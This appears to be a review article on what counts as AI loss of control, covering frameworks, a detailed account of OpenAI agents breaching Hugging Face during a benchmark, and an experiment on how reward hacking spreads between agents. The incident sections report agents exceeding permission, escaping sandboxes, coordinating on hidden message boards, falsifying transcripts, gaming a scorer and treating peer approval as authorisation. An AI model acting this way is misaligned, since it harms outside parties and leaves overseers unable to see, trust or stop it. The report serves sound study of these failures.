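Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe passive loss of control on the scale of a civilisation. They first argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour, so a state or economy that fails to meet basic human needs eventually breaks down.

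If AI systems take over most work, including decision-making, the second cause disappears and the first one weakens. A strike achieves little when the employer does not need the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on wages. Trouble in one area also spreads to others, since companies that gain from replacing workers can spend some of the gains on influencing laws and public opinion. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not. Eventually, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

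This process could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone and without a sudden jump in what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They also state that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

They distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy and may grow wealthier, but their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. Any scale that measures loss of control in dollars would not register relative disempowerment, because output would keep rising while humanity permanently lost the ability to choose its own future.

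Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such stories include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see a threat coming organise against it, and the expectation alone can change events, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička thinks serious social conflict over AI may break out before the technology reaches the level people fear. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that people may fail to coordinate because the institutions they would use to resist are subject to the same pressures.

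Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but does not show that resistance would succeed. Workers, voters and consumers have considerable leverage as long as companies and governments need them, but those who predict disempowerment argue that this need will fade. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when there is the least evidence that it is necessary.

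### Matching the response to the loss

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) grades incidents by the response they call for. Its taxonomy begins well above Deviation because it adopts the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. Where regaining control would be impossible, only earlier preparation can help. For example, power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no software can override, and robots could stop working unless hardware under human control regularly renewed their authorisation. Such measures are meant to make regaining control possible in these cases, though still extremely costly.

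Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases into two kinds. In adversarial incidents, an AI system intentionally works against human control. Accidental incidents have structural causes, such as excessive dependence on AI or a multi-agent system (several agents whose actions affect one another) that moves too fast for people to intervene. This distinction resembles the one between active and passive loss of control, but accidental incidents also include runaway interactions between agents, where people may not have knowingly handed over any control.

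Accidental and adversarial incidents call for different responses. For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. An adversary may adapt to each measure and return as soon as people relax it, so adversarial incidents require deliberate escalation, with more senior officials authorising each step and keeping it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Both kinds of response come in three classes.

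| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disrupts one data centre at most | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Restricts critical infrastructure significantly | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks |
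| 2 | Shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

A response is generally justified only if the incident would do roughly as much damage as the response itself. Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases in which humanity is about to lose control of its future.

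The classes do not match Stix and colleagues' bands. Gruetzemacher's example of a Class 0 incident is a rogue agent that spreads malware using several zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Staff detect the agent and terminate it without touching any critical infrastructure. The malware might have caused billions of dollars of damage by then, which would put the incident in the Bounded band even though it calls for only the mildest class of response.

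Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that the framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident. The second gap is serious because responders must know which kind of incident they face before they choose a response. If they mistake an adversarial incident for an accidental one, they may reset the circuit-breaker and let the system back in.

The accidental kind also includes "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over many years and lose the skills to manage without it. A circuit-breaker is a poor remedy because, at the electricity company, it would cause the blackout that the managers fear and would not bring back the engineers who knew how to run the network by hand.

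### Whether small failures should count

The term "loss of control" conveys very little if its degrees range from an unwanted purchase of eggs to the extinction of humanity. A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced defines the term almost that broadly, since it includes an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Apollo Research warns that people who confuse the degrees may overreact to minor failures and underprepare for serious ones.

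Stix and colleagues largely concede this objection, since they name Deviation as a degree of loss of control but decline to call it loss of control. Gruetzemacher starts with a strict definition but ends up in a similar position, because the framework still needs a category called "sub-LOC" for cases in which oversight has weakened but people can easily regain full control.

Defenders of a graded view reply that a binary definition gives no warning until it is too late. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control may happen so gradually that nobody can identify when it occurred, and that some contained deviations may be early signs of much worse ones. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, waiting for clear evidence might not leave enough time to prepare, at least if AI advances extremely fast and systems often conceal their real aims. Uuk and colleagues note that monitoring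 after release may fail in the most severe cases, because people may be unable to detect the incident or recover from it.

This is a strong argument for recording and investigating small failures, but a separate list of warning signs would allow that without calling them loss of control. A scale of harm also gives little warning, because the harm usually comes after control has been lost. Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox, copies itself to another company's servers and does nothing more before someone deletes it. The harm is close to zero, so the incident is a Deviation, in the same band as the eggs example, yet it reveals far more about the danger than an expensive software fault would. To distinguish such incidents, investigators would have to grade how much control people still had, starting with how long the agent ran before anyone noticed and whether it stopped when told to.

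## What OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages across successive training runs and tests for more than two months by the time the company began shutting down the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Staff had seen warning signs in late May, late June and early July. Separate accounts by Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve.

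### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a program and a flaw in it, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions forbid getting the flag any other way.

OpenAI ran the benchmark with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and left out the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its customers' agents. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests.

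According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI refined that monitoring with hindsight from the incident, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. The two figures may differ because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an impossible task would count as solved if an agent got the flag some other way. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

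About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The model rarely gave up on a task, and some agents had budgets that let them run for days.

### From a note to a break-in

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in the package service asking other agents to "upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access at about that time.

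On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test. They could see that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and it continued.

A week later, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service, and it went down late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised user account and took the service offline. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and the rebuild also erased the messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for the response did not understand at the time that there was a message board or why it mattered.

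On 8 July, agents again got past their isolation by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and reached the public internet. Late that evening, an agent stuck on an impossible task started what became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

On 9 July the agents took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them. Early on 11 July agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose secret credentials, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of linked servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded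 four private code repositories.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction starts two days before the break-in because it draws on logs the agents left at their base. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed, but an agent can try again very quickly. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

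At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The outside investigators suspect that an external process killed them but could not identify it. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an attack by an autonomous system running on an unknown model. The company detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and contained it. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model instead.

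OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking its own infrastructure. They had regained administrator access to the package service on 13 July, and they took full control of a research cluster on 19 July. In a separate run that day, agents built on a different internal model got administrator access using material the earlier agents had left behind.

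On 19 July, unusual account activity finally set off an alert that led OpenAI to act. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, still unaware of any connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

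OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face and more than three weeks after the on-call staff had let the earlier run continue. It called the incident "unprecedented". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the same day that the company had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI has since accepted that some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

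### How the agents divided the work

OpenAI invited researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that were already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

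The collaboration grew out of a mistake about the scoring. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. However, some had read the ExploitGym paper, which Willison dates to 11 May 2026, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI's version did not include it and they could have received full marks by submitting their flags.

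The agents pursued this in several large projects, trying to make the target programs easier, falsify the record of their own work and interfere with the scoring. One agent became the main organiser. It had the same task as the agent that founded the board but a much larger budget, so the founder gave it its notes. The organiser sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the organiser.

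The agents also developed rules for working together. They marked messages HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. An "owner" looked after a shared resource. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents specialised in particular "lanes", and a few coordinators decided who worked on what.

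These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work. It is also unclear how much the collaboration achieved by the agents' own standard, since Wijk and colleagues found no sign that by 13 July the agents had discovered a general way to fool the scorer.

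The agents succeeded in falsifying some records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests, but larger or subtler falsification would have been harder to detect. When the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they wrote about the automated scorer and rarely about hiding anything from people. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the false entries the investigators found in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both accounts can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record.

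### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Some of the experiments could crash the agent that ran them or make its task impossible to complete. Agents volunteered anyway, or let others persuade them to take part. The organiser appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left, and one recruiter asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". The agents were risking their runs and their test scores, so the language makes these exchanges sound more dramatic than they were.

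Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen a flag they had not earned, because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts and fail them. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up. The others urged it on, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. It appears to have gone ahead after a recruiter told it the result would save hundreds of others.

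Self-interest does not fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also shared discoveries that could not help them. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, and described this in their reasoning as altruistic. But the agent that had proposed those scripts removed its own shortly before submitting its answer, because it estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

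Training may explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised communication to habits that spread from this training to situations where the tool was switched off. It also reports that serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This makes the explanation plausible for the message board, but it less clearly explains why agents gave up their own chances. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

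### What the agents wrote about permission

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

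A few agents refused to take part. One saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." More often, agents joined the attack but refused to take certain actions. One could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's servers and chose not to for ethical reasons, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent complied.

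Approval from another agent could also overcome an agent's hesitation. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because its instructions did not cover doing so. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation, although neither agent had the authority to give it.

Hardly any agents considered telling a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for this and found between three and six cases, none of which led to an attempt. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to report to. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

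### What they wanted from Hugging Face

In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion from the attackers' actions, as shown in the part of its timeline that Schneier quotes. The August technical report also says that the agents were looking for solutions to copy.

Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents hoped Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked, which would help them make their flags look legitimate. Many already had their flags and believed that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution was of limited use. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July, and an agent could have several reasons.

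| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned both the scorer and solutions, so these totals hardly distinguish between the two accounts. Classifying each agent by its main motive is more informative. About 60% were classified as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail and consider the two motives often ambiguous.

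The investigators' account is still more convincing, because it explains why agents that already had their flags went on to attack another company. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from commands and files. In a blog post published on 26 August, the same day as its technical report, OpenAI largely agreed with the investigators and called the episode a "failed metagame", meaning that the agents tried to outwit a scoring system they had misunderstood.

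Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they suggest different remedies. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, better protection of the answers might have prevented the attack. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer they could not see, they had no obvious point to stop. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping safely.

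### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI restricted their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the material they saw dated from 7 July or later. They therefore did not examine the first messages in May or the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. The investigation also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The public has only OpenAI's account of the decision to let the run continue on 27 June, although the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

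Within that period, the figures for the message board are fairly reliable. The investigators' first visits gave them only about 285 transcripts, which covered a minority of the attack, as they noted in their drafts. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. To test it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for the author of each. The agents found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more.

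The findings about reasoning and deception are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent reported a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have caught them. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

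OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say the report leaves out nothing important to their conclusions, except where it says otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that some of their editorial decisions reflected a concern that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

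## Whether unauthorised action by many agents is loss of control

Three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered the attack the first real-world case of loss of control. OpenAI was more guarded in August, when it called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control", which implies that real loss of control has not yet happened. Which description is right depends on what a developer must be able to do to count as being in control, and on whether the developer still counts as being in control when nobody at the company knows that anything is wrong.

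### The case that OpenAI lost control

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had permitted.
2. Nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were attacking Hugging Face.
3. People cannot stop an attack that they do not know about.
4. Therefore, from 11 July, when the agents broke in, until 19 July, when staff began to end the runs, OpenAI could not reliably stop its agents and had lost control of them.

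Hardly anyone disputes that the agents exceeded their permission. Their instructions limited each of them to one flaw in one program, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Permission was less clear when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol a hacking exercise with open internet access. According to OpenAI, AISI found two unsanctioned actions, but nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI names this as a possible cause of the incident.

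It is harder to say what OpenAI knew, because a company's knowledge is spread among its staff. One team had noticed the message board and the internet access in May, and on-call staff saw both again in late June. The premise is safe only if it means that nobody knew about the attack on Hugging Face itself.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had already tried to stop the messages and failed. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the company discovered the messages in early July and took away the agents' ability to post them, and that the agents then found another way. In its later account, OpenAI describes the loss of the old messages as only a side effect of repairs. If Fortune is right, a deliberate correction failed, which is close to what most people mean by losing control, whereas on OpenAI's account nobody had yet attempted one. OpenAI's account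 is probably more reliable because it is first-hand, more detailed and not especially flattering to the company.

The weakest point in the argument is the word "cannot". Staff could have ended the test at any moment, for example to save money, and the attack would have ended with it. But they had no reason to stop the agents, so they were able to stop them in one sense and unable in another, like a night guard asleep beside a working alarm.

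The stricter sense fits the idea of a control loop better, because a controller needs feedback as much as a way to stop the system. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, similarly argues that people cannot control what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Taken alone, however, this reasoning is too broad. A payroll program that overpaid staff for eight days before anyone noticed would also be out of control, and few people would describe it that way. Unlike the payroll program, the agents kept finding ways round restrictions. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined after the July repairs began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, agents were exchanging unauthorised messages again. They had undone part of a repair within a day, without knowing that anyone had made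 it.

### The case that it did not

People at OpenAI chose the task, supplied the tools and lowered the safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that some observers therefore found the outcome unsurprising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that OpenAI benefits from stories about dangerous models because investors take the danger as a sign that the models are powerful.

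OpenAI has since provided evidence for part of this view. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This suggests that OpenAI had an effective means of restraint and set it aside, although OpenAI designed the test after the incident and so knew what it had to catch.

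The choice to lower the safeguards helps explain the incident, but it does not show that OpenAI kept control. It matters for assigning blame and for judging how likely a repeat is in ordinary use. It also limits what we can infer from the incident about a model with every safeguard switched on.

The runs ended and the agents lost their access, which is the best reason to deny that the incident was a lasting loss of control. OpenAI did little to bring this about. Hugging Face locked the agents out of its systems and contacted Modal to get them locked out of their base there. Many of the agents had already stopped, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Nobody ordered the agents to stop during the attack, so the incident provides no evidence about whether they would have obeyed.

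Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, attributes the failure to the engineering. She told Booth that sandboxes are "actually notoriously insecure", and that an environment connected to a package service was never truly sealed. Khlaaf has also audited systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet. On this view, the incident reflects the industry's standards more than the power of its models.

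Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, disagrees with Khlaaf about how much improved engineering will help. He asked Booth, if OpenAI could not contain a model of this capability, "what should we expect for future, much more powerful models?" But he also called the incident a wake-up call about security at AI companies, so he and Khlaaf partly agree. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, supports stronger containment but wants people to prepare for the possibility that even best practice will not be good enough. An unnamed OpenAI employee similarly said that the company patches each escape but cannot patch everything a creative AI might try.

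A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but nobody noticed for more than a week because monitoring also failed. Khlaaf's point therefore applies to containment, while the case for loss of control depends mainly on the lack of detection.

The agents were also cheating on a test, not seeking power for its own sake. That is a reason to exclude the incident if the term covers only systems that resist correction in order to gain power, the criterion Uuk and colleagues use in choosing their evidence. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. These agents were gaining a small amount of power over computers in order to get a better score.

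Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, is not very reassured by the agents' motive. Writing in a personal capacity, she said the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, which later, stronger models could extend. She accepts that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators rather than a scorer.

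Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression of a trend, and there is no scale to check it against. Her argument about concealment is stronger, since the agents' tools for faking a transcript would work on anyone who relied on the same record. She is mostly warning about a future loss of control, so one can accept her forecast without calling the July attack a loss of control.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the incident in different ways. On the day of the disclosure he called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). On a podcast that Forkast quotes, he called it "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident". By September he was warning against reading too much into it, telling Axios (2026) that he would not treat Hugging Face as an incident onto which people can "project all sorts of things". He based his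 call for caution on the speed of progress and on abilities that were becoming superhuman. This position allows him to support slowing down without conceding that his company lost control.

### Verdicts under the published definitions

The table applies the definitions and scales from the earlier sections, along with a scale from the Institute for Security and Technology that grades the evidence for loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reserve its highest level, Level 5, for a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" that corrective measures fail to fix, with harm at scale. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in production, three or more warning behaviours in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.

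| Definition or scale | Was the July incident loss of control? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues | No | Regaining control was not extremely costly. Only a surviving foothold that nobody has found would change this |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* | No | Staff had a clear path to regaining control once they knew |
| EU Code, if losing one ability is enough | Yes | OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
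| EU Code, if people must lose all three abilities | Unclear | Whether staff are able to shut down a run when they do not know that they need to |
| Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Probably, until 19 July | Whether responders knew enough in June to have prevented the attack |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Yes, if the breach was serious harm | How much weight to give to stolen credentials, four private repositories and five datasets |
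| Uuk and colleagues | Yes by the wording | Their review of the evidence covers only systems that seek power |
| General Chinese definition, Tsinghua CISS | Yes | The agents did not pursue the intended objective |
| "Behavioural" Chinese definition | Probably not | The known consequences were not physical |
| Bands of Stix and colleagues | Probably a Deviation | The total cost, since the Bounded band begins at about $1.4 billion |
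| Active or passive loss | Mostly active | The agents evaded isolation, but staff also let an earlier run continue |
| Gruetzemacher's classes | Below Class 0 | The strict definition on which the classes depend is not met |
| Evidence levels, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Close to Level 4 | Whether a test inside a company can stand in for incidents in production |

Most of these answers depend on what the words mean. For example, both readings of the EU Code can be applied to the same facts and give different results.

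Three factual disputes could change some of the answers. One is how much OpenAI's responders understood in June and early July. If they knew that agents were cooperating to reach outside systems, the company knew enough to prevent the attack and failed to act. That would be negligence more than inability, and the institute's definition depends on inability.

Another dispute is whether the agents' false entries reached the logs that OpenAI's monitors see. OpenAI says it never observed this happening. If agents could falsify what a human overseer reads, people had also lost a reliable way to find out what the agents had done.

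The third is the full extent of the activity. US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman in September about evidence of a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than OpenAI had disclosed, in which agents hijacked public websites to coordinate. Two days earlier, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, had reported that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about one such site. The strict verdict of "No" assumes that the known activity is all there was, so these reports make it less secure. They do not overturn it, because using an outside website as a message board does not make agents extremely costly to stop.

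### When no single agent is the problem

Most of the definitions refer to "a system" or "a model", which leaves open how they apply to a group of agents. A developer may be able to stop each agent individually but not control what they do together.

The number of agents partly explains this. Suppose an agent stays within its permissions in 999 runs out of 1,000. If 1,200 such agents run independently, the chance that at least one exceeds them is 1 − 0.999<sup>1200</sup>, or about 70%. With 20,000 agents, it is a near certainty. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July, so even a very reliable model would probably have produced some breaches. If the agents had been isolated from one another, each breach would have helped only the agent responsible, but the message board let hundreds of agents use stolen credentials that one had found.

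A group of agents can also outlast its members. The founder of the main board handed its notes to a successor, and agents running on a different model later used material that earlier ones had left behind. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents passed their efforts on to two later generations and went undetected for weeks. Ending one run therefore does not end the project. The quick return of the message boards in July suggests that even erasing everything may not end it. The new agents could not read the old messages, but similar training had left them inclined to look for each other.

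The July group could nevertheless be shut down, because all its agents were running in one company's tests. A large share of them stopped on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, although the lack of useful information about the scorer probably contributed. This is modest evidence that an abrupt, general stop works on a group of this kind.

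People therefore control a group of agents only if somebody has both a view of the whole group and authority over it. OpenAI had the authority but did not have a view of the whole group. If agents from several companies were cooperating, each company could stop only its own agents. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) makes a similar point about a single company: the incident involved an agent system, which includes tools, permissions, network paths and monitoring as well as a model. Replacing only the model would have removed just one of the causes.

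### How cheating spreads between agents

The July agents differed in how readily they broke the rules, and some did so only after seeing that others had. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of influence in 17 experiments whose design and predictions were registered in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models.

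Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that merely returned the expected answers, and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain why if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by a forbidden method.

In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of code that their teammates had submitted. An automatic check usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Vaid planted a cheat in the record and changed one detail at a time to measure each detail's effect. The figures below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the conditions of those experiments also differed in other ways.

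| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning against it | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

Agents cheated even without an example to follow. In the first round of one experiment, when the record was still empty, 133 of 408 team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents seem to have taken a description of how the check worked as a hint about what it would let through.

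The effect varied widely between models. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Contagion in teams of agents is therefore avoidable, and training may reduce it.

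Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. None of the work was labelled accepted. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

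Cheating did not always carry over to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had begun with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

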